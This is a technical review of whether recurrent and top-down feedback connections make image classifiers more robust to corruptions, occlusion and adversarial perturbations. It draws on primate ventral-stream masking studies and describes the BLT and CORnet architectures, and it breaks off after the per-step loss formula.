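# Recurrent and top-down feedback processing as a source of robustness in vision models

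## Feedforward models, recurrent connections and three kinds of disturbance

Recurrent processing in a vision model means that a network's earlier activity for an image affects its later activity for the same image. Most image classifiers are instead feedforward networks, in which activity passes from input to output once, with no loops. The primate visual cortex has many connections within areas and from higher areas back to lower ones, and researchers have built networks with similar loops partly in the hope that they will classify poor images more accurately. An image can be poor because of noise or fog, because something blocks part of the object, or because somebody has computed a small change that makes the model misclassify it. Whether loops help in any of these cases depends a good deal on how one measures the benefit.

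### One pass through a convolutional classifier

The typical feedforward classifier is a convolutional network, which takes an image as a grid of pixel brightness values. The first layer slides a set of kernels, which are small grids of weights, across the image. At every position, it multiplies each kernel's weights by the pixel values beneath them, adds up the products and a constant, and sets negative results to zero. This yields one feature map per kernel, a grid that shows where in the image a certain pattern occurs, such as a vertical edge. The next layer applies its own kernels to those maps, so it responds to combinations of edges. Between layers, a pooling step usually shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small block. A final readout turns the last maps into one score per class, and the network outputs the class with the highest score.

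Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, used a small network of this type. It has two convolutional layers of 32 kernels each and recognizes computer-generated digits in images of 32 by 32 pixels. The first layer has 320 parameters (nine weights and one constant per kernel). The second has 9,248, because each of its kernels takes input from all 32 maps of the first layer. The readout for ten digits adds 330, for a total of 9,898.

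### Lateral and top-down connections

All the connections in that network are bottom-up, meaning they run from a lower layer to a higher one. Lateral connections link units within one layer, and top-down feedback runs from a higher layer to a lower one during recognition. Either creates a loop, so the order of events matters. A recurrent network therefore works in time steps, each of which is one round of updating its layers as it processes the image.

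Suppose a toy network has three layers, for edges, parts and whole objects, with one unit in each. Every bottom-up weight is 1, every lateral weight is 0.1 and every top-down weight is 0.2. The image contains a faint edge of strength 0.5. At the first time step, the lateral and top-down inputs are zero because they depend on earlier activity, so all three units take the value 0.5. A feedforward network with the same bottom-up weights would compute these same values and then stop.

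At the second time step, the image supplies 0.5 again. The edge unit now also receives 0.05 from its own earlier activity and 0.1 from the part unit, and rises to 0.65. The part unit receives that 0.65 from below, 0.05 laterally and 0.1 from the object unit, and reaches 0.8. The object unit has nothing above it, so it receives only 0.8 from below and 0.05 laterally, and reaches 0.85. Activity in the object layer has influenced only the part layer so far, and reaches the edge layer at the third time step.

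The loop has amplified the faint edge, but it would have amplified an equally strong speck of noise just as much. Loops are useful only if the network has many units and a mixture of positive and negative weights, so that activity that fits the rest of the pattern grows while other activity shrinks. Training has to find those weights, and having loops in the network does not guarantee that it will.

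Top-down feedback is easy to confuse with backpropagation, the algorithm that trains nearly all of these networks, including feedforward ones. During training, the network classifies a labeled image, and a loss function expresses the mismatch between the output and the label as a number. Backpropagation then works from the output layer downward to calculate how each weight affects that number, and the training procedure adjusts the weights. After training, nothing runs backward in a feedforward network. Top-down feedback operates in the trained network, where it changes activity rather than weights.

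In *Predify*, Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021) separated the effect of feedback during recognition from the effect of training. They took networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, added top-down connections, trained only those, and then froze every weight. The image also stays constant during recognition, so only the activity changes from one time step to the next. At step 0, the accuracy equals that of the original feedforward network by construction. The update rule uses a gradient during recognition to adjust the units' activity, which is not further training because the weights stay fixed.

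### Corruptions and ImageNet-C

A corruption is a disturbance that is not designed to fool the model. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a widely used test of robustness to corruptions. The test applies 15 corruptions from four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital artifacts) to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity. The rules allow training on ordinary ImageNet images and on other distortions, but discourage training on the 15 test corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a model handles corruptions it has not seen in training.

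The score starts from the error rate $E_{s,c}^{f}$ of a model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of a fixed reference model, the early convolutional network AlexNet, and then average over the 15 types:

$$CE_c^{f}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}},\qquad mCE^{f}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}CE_c^{f}$$

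Suppose a model misclassifies 25, 35, 45, 55 and 65 percent of foggy images at the five severity levels, while AlexNet misclassifies 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 percent. The model's error rates sum to 225 and AlexNet's to 300, so the model's corruption error for fog is 225/300, or 75 percent. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 percent by definition. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) uses the same formula and mentions that research groups have run ImageNet-C with slightly different pipelines, so a small gap between figures from two papers is weak evidence that one model is more robust.

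A recurrent model with a better mean corruption error may simply be a better classifier. A network that makes fewer errors on clean images will usually make fewer on corrupted ones too, even if corruption reduces its accuracy just as much. In the 2019 measurements, the feedforward network ResNet-50 had a clean error of 23.9 percent, against AlexNet's 43.5, and a mean corruption error of 76.7. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative version, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing. By that measure, they found negligible change between the AlexNet and ResNet classifiers.

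### Occlusion

Occlusion hides part of the object, and the simplest way to grade it is by the percentage hidden, with accuracy reported at each level. This makes models easy to compare, but it is crude, since covering a mug's handle makes the mug harder to recognize than covering the same area of its blank side. The type of occlusion also matters, because deleting part of an object removes evidence, while an actual occluder also adds its own edges and shapes, some of which may count toward the wrong class.

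Spoerer and colleagues tested occlusion with two kinds of images, making each kind harder by adding more fragments or digits. In their "digit debris" images, 10, 30 or 50 fragments of digits lie over the one digit that the network should name. In "digit clutter", three, four or five whole digits overlap and the network has to name them all, so suppressing the occluder would be a mistake. They measured the error rate in each condition and how steeply it rose as the conditions got harder. Their results are hard to compare with those of studies that delete part of the image, because fragment counts do not convert into a percentage hidden.

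### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small, bounded change to an image, computed to make a model misclassify it. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that does the most damage within a limit:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $f$ the model and $L$ the loss, which is high when the model is wrong. The norm $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the change. Under the max norm ($p=\infty$), no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$ (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). A common choice of $\epsilon$ for small color images is 8/255, or eight steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

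The score is robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation size. Both have to be stated because nobody can solve the maximization exactly for a large network. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that an attack that doesn't find the worst perturbation gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, so a high score may reflect either a strong model or a poor attack.

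The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, is the cheapest of the standard attacks. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image once, and moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains that the method was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change that fools a model. A model's ability to withstand it is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

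Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in smaller steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient each time, and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the permitted range. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi\big(x^{k}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^{k}),y))\big)$$

where $\Pi$ is the pulling back. The index $k$ counts rounds of the attack and has nothing to do with the time steps of a recurrent network, which runs through all its time steps afresh in every round. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from many random points within the range and kept reaching similar losses, which is their reason for treating it as about the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone.

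Both methods as described are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its gradients. A black-box attacker has only the model's outputs, or computes the perturbation on another model and hopes that it also fools the target. Black-box attacks are usually much weaker. Mądry and colleagues' best network on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, kept 46 percent accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and more than 64 percent against black-box attacks.

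If the order is reversed, something is wrong with the evaluation, and the most likely cause is gradient masking. A model with gradient masking resists gradient-based attacks because its gradients are uninformative, but damaging perturbations still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine published defenses that claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on this effect, and new attacks broke six of them completely and one partly. The paper lists repeated computation, of the kind recurrent networks perform, among the causes.

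### Why robustness to one disturbance does not carry over

Corruption scores average over disturbances drawn without regard to the model, whereas robust accuracy measures performance under the worst disturbance available. These disturbances can differ greatly in effect. For example, a unit might add up 3,072 input values (a color image of 32 by 32 pixels) with weights that are all 0.01 or −0.01. If every input moves by 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by about 0.96. If the inputs instead move by the same amount in random directions, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical change in the total is about 55 times smaller. A model can therefore handle random disturbances well and still fail under aligned ones.

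Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. Their undefended network misclassified 89.4 percent of FGSM images. Training on images with each pixel randomly shifted up or down by the same $\epsilon$ only reduced the error to 86.2 percent, while training on adversarial images reduced it to 17.9 percent.

Whether adversarial robustness and robustness to common perturbations are separate properties, and to what extent, is still debatable. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, concluded from their experiments that the two are independent. That seems too strong, since Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one adversarial defense gave substantial robustness to common perturbations. But other researchers had already bypassed that defense with adversarial attacks, so even in this case we can't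 infer adversarial robustness from good performance under noise.

Occlusion is a different problem from noise, because smoothing away random speckle does not identify which of two clean edges belongs to the occluder. Results can also differ between types of occlusion. In the digit experiments of Spoerer and colleagues, recurrent networks lost less accuracy than feedforward ones as debris increased, but they did not lose less as more digits were added to the clutter.

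### What a recurrent model needs to beat

A recurrent model may outperform a feedforward one for reasons other than recurrence itself. Lateral connections add parameters, raising the count in the small digit network from 9,898 to 28,330, and extra time steps add computation. The recurrent model's training may also have differed, for instance by using a loss at every time step or noisier images. Any of these differences could improve robustness by itself. Mądry and colleagues, for example, found that larger feedforward networks resist adversarial attacks better.

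A matched control is a comparison model with the same number of parameters, amount of computation or training data as the model being tested. The choice of control affects how much of a gain in accuracy is credited to recurrence, as Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues (2020) show in *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy*. On clean ImageNet images, their feedforward baseline, with 11.0 million parameters, reached 58.42 percent accuracy, and a network with added lateral connections and 28.9 million parameters reached 64.37 percent. A deeper feedforward network, also with 28.9 million parameters, reached 62.68 percent, so adding depth instead of recurrence gave about 70 percent of the gain of almost six points.

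The remaining 1.7 points still cannot be attributed to the recurrent connections alone, because the recurrent network also computes for longer. Spoerer and colleagues therefore trained another feedforward network that performs the same sequence of operations as the recurrent one but has separate weights for every step. It was more accurate than the recurrent network, but with 212.7 million parameters it was also over seven times as large.

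Recurrent networks do not always outperform feedforward controls of roughly similar size. In the digit clutter task, a feedforward network with larger kernels made fewer errors than a network whose only recurrent connections were top-down (13.97 percent against 15.80 percent with five digits). Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte (2018), in *Corrigendum*, confirmed the difference with a corrected statistical test. The two networks were only loosely matched in size, with 26,794 parameters in the feedforward network and 19,114 in the top-down one.

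Choksi and colleagues' design removes one of these difficulties because the network uses the same bottom-up weights at every step, including step 0. Any change in accuracy between steps must therefore come from the added feedback processing. The cause could still be the extra parameters and computation that feedback brings, and a feedforward network given the same additions might also have improved.

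## Why the primate visual system suggests that recurrence helps

People and monkeys recognize objects in conditions where many feedforward networks fail, and their visual cortex has many recurrent loops. We can infer that these loops explain the difference, and that similar loops would improve a network, only if the cortical loops act fast enough to affect recognition, matter for difficult images in particular, and do something that extra feedforward layers could not do equally well. There is good evidence for the first two conditions, but the evidence for the third is much weaker.

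The ventral stream is the sequence of cortical areas that recognizes objects. It starts with the primary visual cortex (V1), where neurons respond to small features such as edges, and ends with the inferotemporal cortex (IT), where the pattern of activity indicates which object is in view. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions*, a review by Wyatte, Jilk and O'Reilly (2014), reports that the connections running back down the stream are nearly as dense as those running up. It argues that this feedback helps with recognition itself, and disputes the traditional view that the upward connections do the recognizing and the downward ones serve attention afterwards. Attention signals from the frontal and parietal cortex take at least 150 to 170 milliseconds (ms) after an image appears to reach the early visual areas. But IT starts responding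 after 80 to 100 ms, categorization takes until about 150 ms, and feedback can travel from one area to the one just below it in as little as 10 ms. That leaves time for a few exchanges between neighboring areas before recognition is complete.

Wyatte and colleagues illustrate what these exchanges might achieve with a bicycle that has only its wheels visible. The wheels activate some of the IT neurons that respond to bicycles. Feedback from those neurons then activates lower-level neurons that respond to handlebars and frames, even though the image contains neither. These in turn send activity back up, until IT responds much as it would to a whole bicycle. This is a hypothesis, and some parts of it have better evidence than others. In one experiment in the review, researchers cooled a motion-sensitive area of the monkey cortex to switch it off temporarily, and the areas below it responded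 much less to moving bars, especially faint ones. So feedback does amplify weak signals, but the experiment did not test whether it fills in missing parts.

### Backward masking

Most experiments on people interrupt recurrent processing by backward masking. The target image appears for a few hundredths of a second, followed by a second image, the mask, which is often a meaningless texture. In *Beyond core object recognition* (Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh et al., 2019), the target lasts 34 ms and the mask appears 17 ms after it ends, which is 51 ms after the target first appears.

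If signals from both images travel up the ventral stream at the same speed, the mask's signals reach every area 51 ms after the target's, so the first sweep of target signals stays ahead of the mask all the way up. But by the time feedback about the target returns to a lower area, that area may already be responding to the mask, in which case the two signals no longer match. A mask should therefore considerably impair recognition that needs longer exchanges between areas, with little effect on recognition that needs only the first sweep. It cannot remove recurrence altogether, since a round trip between neighboring areas may take less than 51 ms.

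An older theory, by Breitmeyer and Ganz, explains masking without feedback. It proposes that the mask's signals travel through a faster channel and catch up with the target's, so masking would also damage the first sweep. Mohsenzadeh, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes*, found some evidence that this may happen. They showed 17 people sequences of 11 images at 17 or 34 ms per image and tried to identify the middle image from brain signals. The signals carried less information about the image than when images were shown slowly, and the information peaked at 96 or 100 ms instead of 121 ms.

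Something had therefore disturbed processing within the first 100 ms, before feedback from the highest areas has much time to act. An ordinary single mask may disrupt processing less, because in this procedure images also precede the target. Mohsenzadeh and colleagues also suspect that local recurrence is active from the start, in which case even the earliest signals are not purely feedforward. The time at which the signals best distinguished faces from objects moved the other way, from 136 ms under slow presentation to 169 and then 197 ms at the faster rates. A purely feedforward process would have taken about the same time in each case.

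Evidence that does not rely on masks comes from transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses a magnetic pulse to briefly disrupt a small region of cortex. In a study that Wyatte and colleagues review, pulses to the earliest visual areas made people worse at spotting animals in images, even when the pulse came 90 to 210 ms after the image appeared. By then the first signals have passed through those areas. But low-contrast parts of an image produce slower feedforward signals, which the pulse may have disrupted.

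### Masking and occluded objects

Rajaei and colleagues showed 15 people brief images of a camel, a deer, a car or a motorcycle, with black circles hiding 0, 60 or 80 percent of the object. The 0 percent images also contained circles, but not over the object, so the circles alone could not explain a difference between conditions. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) recorded the magnetic fields around each person's head every millisecond. For each millisecond, the researchers trained a linear classifier to distinguish two of the objects using the sensor readings, then tested it on readings left out of training. In this technique, called decoding, accuracy above 50 percent means that the brain signals at that moment carry information about the object.

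Without a mask, decoding of the fully visible objects rose above chance at 79 ms and peaked at 139 ms. With 60 percent occlusion, it rose above chance at 123 ms and peaked at 199 ms. Because a weak signal can look like a late one, the researchers also trained classifiers on one occlusion level and tested them on the other. If occlusion only weakened the signal, classifiers trained on the strong signals should have transferred better than those trained on the weak ones. The researchers found no such asymmetry, which fits a delay better than a weakened signal.

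With the mask, decoding accuracy at 60 percent occlusion no longer differed significantly from chance, and between 185 and 237 ms it was significantly lower than without the mask. For fully visible objects, the mask made no significant difference. In a separate group of 16 people, who pressed a key to name each object, masking also reduced accuracy only when the object was occluded. At 80 percent occlusion, people still named the objects better than chance, but decoding failed even without a mask, so the MEG evidence comes from a single level of occlusion.

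Rajaei and colleagues infer that the mask leaves the first feedforward sweep intact because it has no effect on the recognition of visible objects. This is plausible, but a fully visible motorcycle provides more than enough information to distinguish it from a camel. The mask could slightly damage the feedforward signals without reducing accuracy on visible objects, and the same damage could still reduce accuracy when most of the motorcycle is hidden.

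They also compared people with two image classifiers, but the conclusion about recurrence is harder to defend here. Their feedforward model was the eight-layer AlexNet. Their recurrent model was a 152-layer ResNet, which they redescribed as a five-layer network with loops. They could do this because each ResNet block adds its output to its input, much as a recurrent layer might update its activity at each time step. But unrolling a recurrent network, or writing it out as a deeper feedforward one, produces repeated layers that share weights, whereas a standard ResNet has separate weights in every block. Rajaei and colleagues cite earlier work in which sharing the weights reduced accuracy only slightly.

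AlexNet and the 152-layer ResNet each have about 60 million parameters, learned from ImageNet, and matched people on fully visible objects. AlexNet fell behind people on occluded objects, while the ResNet reached human accuracy after 13 stages of processing at 60 percent occlusion and 43 stages at 80 percent. Of the two, only the ResNet's activity correlated with the MEG signals under occlusion. Harder images needed more stages, but this doesn't show that loops are necessary, because the ResNet computes the same output whether we describe it as deep or recurrent. Rajaei and colleagues more or less concede this when they write that the key is the number of nonlinear operations, which can come from extra layers or extra iterations.

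### Images that monkeys solve late

Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) used AlexNet's errors to find images that were difficult for any reason, not only occlusion. They tested AlexNet, two monkeys and 88 people on 1,320 images of ten types of object, including cluttered, occluded and deformed ones. The monkeys and people saw each image for 100 ms and then chose which of two objects it had contained. The researchers measured accuracy as d′, where 0 is chance and higher is better. They found 266 "challenge" images, on which primates outperformed AlexNet by at least 1.5 units, and 149 "control" images, on which the two differed by no more than 0.4.

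Kar and colleagues recorded the response to each image at 424 sites in the monkeys' IT. For every 10 ms window, they trained decoders to identify the object from the activity, and noted when the decoders became as accurate as the monkeys. The median time was 115 ms for the control images and 145 ms for the challenge images. They mention an estimate that successive stages of the ventral stream are about 10 to 15 ms apart, so the 30 ms delay corresponds to two or three further stages of processing.

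IT neurons began responding to both sets of images at almost exactly the same time (the difference was 0.17 ms), and around 150 ms they fired 17 percent more for the challenge images. Slower arrival of the challenge images in IT is therefore unlikely to explain the delay. After the researchers equalized the brightness, contrast and similar properties of the two sets, a delay of about 24 ms remained. It was about 28 ms when the monkeys looked at the images without doing the task, and about 34 ms in other monkeys that had never learned the task, so deliberate effort and laboratory training are unlikely causes.

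Masking results are consistent with the idea that recurrence helps. When a mask followed an image shown for 34 ms, accuracy was 0.5 d′ lower for challenge images than for control images. The gap was 0.81 at 67 ms and 0.40 at 167 ms, and it disappeared at 267 ms, presumably because recurrent processing had finished before the mask appeared.

Occlusion and object size were very weak predictors of how late IT solved an image. The accuracy gap between AlexNet and the monkeys was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.44. So we can't assume that every occluded image needs recurrence, or that clean-looking images never do.

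Kar and colleagues also used networks to predict IT activity. AlexNet accounted for 44 percent of the explainable variation at 90 to 110 ms, but for less than 20 percent later on, when IT solved many of the challenge images. CORnet, a shallow recurrent network, predicted the late activity better. Several feedforward networks with more than 20 layers also did better, beating shallower feedforward networks by about six percentage points. These deeper networks failed on fewer images, and IT solved the remaining ones even later. Kar and colleagues suggest that added depth partly reproduces what the cortex does with loops. This interpretation fits the result with the 152-layer ResNet, and it makes late IT activity poor evidence for recurrent models over deep feedforward ones.

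### Which connections are responsible

A delay is also little help in identifying which loops are involved. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* (2018) points out that changing responses in IT could come from several kinds of circuit performing different computations. Rajaei and colleagues favor local recurrence, partly because the strongest information about the object stayed around the same sensors from 110 to 200 ms and feedback from the prefrontal cortex mostly arrives after that. They do not rule out longer loops, especially for objects on natural backgrounds.

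Kar and DiCarlo (2021) tested one of the longer loops directly. They used a drug to inactivate parts of the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain, while recording from IT in monkeys that were identifying objects. This degraded the information in IT from about 150 ms onward and made the monkeys worse at recognizing the late-solved images. This is stronger evidence than a delay because the researchers intervened on part of the loop. However, the prefrontal cortex also contributes to attention, so this loop may do something different from the quick exchanges between neighboring visual areas.

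*Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (Xie, Singer and colleagues, 2025) used masking to find out where and when recurrence changes activity in the human brain. Participants saw 24 everyday objects on natural backgrounds, with a mask either 17 ms or 600 ms after the image. The late mask leaves time for recurrent processing, so a difference between the two conditions should reveal its effects. The study recorded electrical signals from the scalp (EEG) in 31 people for precise timing, and measured blood flow in the brain (fMRI) in 27 for precise location.

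Decoders trained in one masking condition performed much worse in the other from about 120 ms, so the early mask changed the pattern of activity as well as weakening it. Combining the two kinds of recording, Xie and colleagues found an effect in the early visual cortex at around 100 ms, and later effects, at about 175 and 300 ms, in the lateral occipital cortex, a higher area that responds to objects. When they compared brain activity with the layers of AlexNet, activity in the lateral occipital cortex was most similar to a middle layer under the early mask and to the last layer under the late mask. Recurrence therefore seems to move this area from moderately complex features toward features closer to whole objects, although the results don't show whether recurrence creates new features or strengthens existing ones.

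The early mask reduced accuracy in the EEG task from about 88 to 79 percent, even though none of these objects was artificially occluded. This seems to conflict with the finding of Rajaei and colleagues that masking affects only occluded objects. Their study had half as many participants, only four objects and plainer images, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Recurrence probably contributes to ordinary recognition too, and more so when the image is difficult.

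### From the cortex to a trained network

Even if cortical loops are essential to primates, an artificial network may not need them. The brain has a limited number of visual areas and gets more processing from them by reusing them, which Rajaei and colleagues suggest is why the visual system is recurrent. An engineer can instead add layers with their own weights, which gave Spoerer and colleagues better accuracy on ImageNet but required many more parameters. If this argument is right, recurrence should allow a network to be smaller and perhaps to spend more steps on harder images. The brain data do not establish that recurrence would also make it more robust than an equally deep feedforward network.

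Artificial networks also differ from the brain in how they are trained. If the bicycle hypothesis is right, cortical feedback has somehow learned that wheels go with handlebars. The feedback loops in an artificial network learn whatever lowers the training loss, and filling in missing parts may do little to lower that loss if the network trains only on clear images of whole objects.

The biological evidence that recurrence helps is weakest for adversarial perturbations. The images in the masking experiments and in the recordings of late-solved images were occluded, cluttered or otherwise hard to recognize, but they were not optimized to mislead the viewer. Robustness to one kind of disturbance often fails to carry over to another, so these results give little reason to expect that recurrence will stop an attacker who has access to the model's gradients.

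## How recurrence is built into a vision model: CORnet and its relatives

Most recurrent vision models follow some version of one update rule, and they differ mainly in which of its terms they keep. For layer $l$ at time step $t$, the rule is

$$h_t^{l}=\sigma\big(B^{l}*h_{t}^{l-1}+L^{l}*h_{t-1}^{l}+T^{l}*h_{t-1}^{l+1}+b^{l}\big)$$

Here $h_t^{l}$ is the activity of layer $l$ at step $t$, a stack of feature maps, and $h_t^{0}$ is the image, which is the same at every step. The bottom-up, lateral and top-down connections into the layer have kernels $B^{l}$, $L^{l}$ and $T^{l}$. The symbol $*$ denotes convolution, $b^{l}$ is a constant for each feature map, and $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. At the first step, $t=0$, the lateral and top-down terms are zero. The kernels have no time index because the network uses the same weights at every step.

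This rule simplifies the one that Spoerer and colleagues used in their digit networks. Their $\sigma$ also includes a normalization, which makes strongly active features at the same location slightly suppress each other. Because of pooling, the second layer's maps are half the height and width of the first layer's. The top-down connection therefore uses a transposed convolution, which spreads each value over a larger patch and doubles the map's height and width.

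Deleting terms from the rule gives four architectures, named after the connections that remain:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{B:}\quad & h^{l}=\sigma(B^{l}*h^{l-1}+b^{l})\\
\text{BL:}\quad & h_t^{l}=\sigma(B^{l}*h_t^{l-1}+L^{l}*h_{t-1}^{l}+b^{l})\\
\text{BT:}\quad & h_t^{l}=\sigma(B^{l}*h_t^{l-1}+T^{l}*h_{t-1}^{l+1}+b^{l})\\
\text{BLT:}\quad & h_t^{l}=\sigma(B^{l}*h_t^{l-1}+L^{l}*h_{t-1}^{l}+T^{l}*h_{t-1}^{l+1}+b^{l})
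\end{aligned}$$

B is the ordinary feedforward network, and it needs no time index because running it again on the same image would give the same result. Spoerer and colleagues ran the other three for four time steps. Each recurrent connection adds 9,216 weights (32 × 32 pairs of maps, with nine weights per pair). BT has one such connection because only the first of its two convolutional layers has another above it. BL has two, and BLT has three. BLT has 37,546 parameters, almost four times as many as B.

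Lateral connections also enlarge the part of the image that can affect a unit. In B, a first-layer unit depends on a patch of 3 by 3 pixels. In BL, the same unit also receives the earlier activity of its neighbors, which depended on their own neighbors, so by the fourth step a patch of 9 by 9 pixels affects it. Spoerer and colleagues suggest that a feedforward control with larger kernels did fairly well partly because its units also covered more of the image, which may have given it some of the benefits of recurrence.

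BLT had the lowest error, or very nearly the lowest, on all the occlusion tasks. Those networks only classified small images of digits, but the Kietzmann Lab's *BLT VS* extends the BLT design and comes in versions trained on ImageNet and on ecoset, another image collection.

### The three CORnet circuits

CORnet is a family of networks that researchers at MIT designed to model the primate ventral stream. *CORnet* (Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2018) introduced three members, CORnet-Z, CORnet-R and CORnet-S. Each has four areas, which the researchers assign to V1, V2, V4 and IT, listed here in their order along the stream. The networks differ in the circuit inside each area.

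CORnet-Z ("zero") has no recurrence. Each area consists of one convolution, the usual nonlinearity and a pooling step. It reached 48 percent accuracy on ImageNet after less than 20 hours of training on a single graphics card, compared with 58 percent accuracy for AlexNet. It predicted neural responses about as well as AlexNet did.

CORnet-R ("recurrent") adds a loop within each area. A first convolution shrinks the incoming maps. The area then adds its stored state (initially zero) to the result, passes the sum through a second convolution, and stores the output as its new state. A signal takes one time step to cross each area, unlike in the update rule above, so the image affects V1 at the first step and reaches IT only at the fourth. Kubilius and colleagues regard this timing as closer to biology, though they expected it to matter little without feedback between areas. The network they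 first released did not work this way, so the DiCarlo Lab later issued a corrected version, CORnet-RT, and reports no major differences between the two.

CORnet-S ("skip") is the version that most later work uses. Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019), in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, describe it in detail. It processes an image as follows:

- The V1 area turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 64 maps of 56 by 56, using two convolutions and a pooling step. It has no loop, which saves computation.
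- The V2 area starts with a 1×1 convolution, which mixes the maps at each position without using neighboring positions, and increases their number to 128. Another 1×1 convolution expands that number fourfold, a 3×3 convolution combines neighboring positions, and a final 1×1 convolution brings the number back down to 128.
- A skip connection carries the activity from before the expansion around these last three convolutions and adds it to their output. The convolutions therefore only have to compute a correction to the activity.
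- The area then runs again with its own output as the input, and discards the original input. On the first pass, the 3×3 convolution and the skip connection also halve the height and width of the maps.
- V4 and IT have the same circuit with more maps, 256 and 512. V2 makes two passes, V4 makes four and IT makes two, which was the smallest configuration that gave the best scores.
- The decoder averages each of IT's 512 maps over all positions, and computes a weighted sum of the averages for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

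CORnet-S has no feedback between areas. In the update rule, its top-down term is zero everywhere, and its bottom-up term acts only on an area's first pass. Each area completes all its passes before the next area starts, so activity in IT cannot change activity in V2 or V4 for the same image. The network cannot use a guess about the whole object to fill in its parts at a lower level, as the bicycle hypothesis proposes. Its results therefore cannot show what top-down feedback does.

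### Unrolling and residual networks

The design of CORnet-S comes from residual networks, or ResNets. In *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, Liao and Poggio (2016) showed how close the two kinds of network are. If $K$ stands for the convolutions inside a loop and $h_0$ for the activity that enters it, a simple recurrent layer with a skip connection computes

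$$h_t=h_{t-1}+K(h_{t-1})$$

Unrolling this for three steps gives

$$h_1=h_0+K(h_0),\qquad h_2=h_1+K(h_1),\qquad h_3=h_2+K(h_2)$$

A ResNet with three blocks computes the same thing, but with separate weights $K_1$, $K_2$ and $K_3$. The recurrent layer is the special case in which all three are equal. An area of CORnet-S differs from the recurrent layer only in details, such as the change of map size on the first pass.

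Networks with lateral and top-down connections also unroll, but the result has more skip connections. Over four time steps, the longest path through the two-layer BLT and BT networks is eight layers, because a signal can go up to the second layer, return to the first at the next step, and repeat. In BL, a signal can move up only once, so the longest path is five layers. BT and BL therefore differ in effective depth as well as in the direction of their loops, which makes it harder to attribute a difference in accuracy to direction.

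A recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of time steps can be unrolled into a feedforward network with the same outputs by copying its trained weights into each layer. The two networks are equally robust, and the same adversarial perturbations work on both. Any advantage specific to recurrence must therefore be narrower. A recurrent network needs fewer parameters, and sharing weights may lead training to a different solution than separate weights would. It could also keep running until its activity settles, in which case no fixed depth would match it on every image.

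Liao and Poggio tested how weight sharing affects accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. ResNets with shared weights kept most of the accuracy of those with separate weights. A network with two layers and connections in both directions between them, read out at step 10, outperformed ordinary ResNets while using shared weights and fewer parameters. This result favors recurrence, but the network had an additional layer as well as additional loops, and the experiment did not include corrupted or adversarial images.

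Accuracy also dropped when the network used the same batch normalization at every step. Batch normalization rescales each feature map using averages collected during training, and those averages differ from one step to the next. Accuracy recovered when each step had its own averages. CORnet-S also normalizes each pass separately, so its passes share convolution weights but are not quite identical. A network with separate averages for each step has none for steps it did not reach in training, so you can't simply run it for longer on a difficult image.

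Whether CORnet-S is "shallow" depends on how its repeated layers are counted. Kubilius and colleagues give it a depth of 15, counting each repeated layer once. They argued in 2018 that if repeats counted, a network with shared weights would seem no simpler than one with separate weights, which they found counterintuitive. Counting each layer once is reasonable if the aim is to match layers to brain areas. But the five extra passes each involve at least three convolutions, so the signal goes through 30 or more layers before it reaches the output. A 15-layer feedforward control would do much less processing than CORnet-S, and if it were less robust, the missing depth could be the reason.

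### How readout and the training loss shape later steps

A recurrent network can produce an answer at every time step, and the training loss determines which of these answers have to be right. Spoerer and colleagues attached the readout to every step and added up the losses:

$$E=\sum_{t=0}^{3}\ell(\hat y_t,\,y)$$

Here $\hat y_t$ is the network's output at step $t$, $y$ is the correct label and $\ell$ is the loss for one step. CORnet uses only the output of IT's last pass, so its loss is $\ell(\hat y_{\text{last}},y)$.

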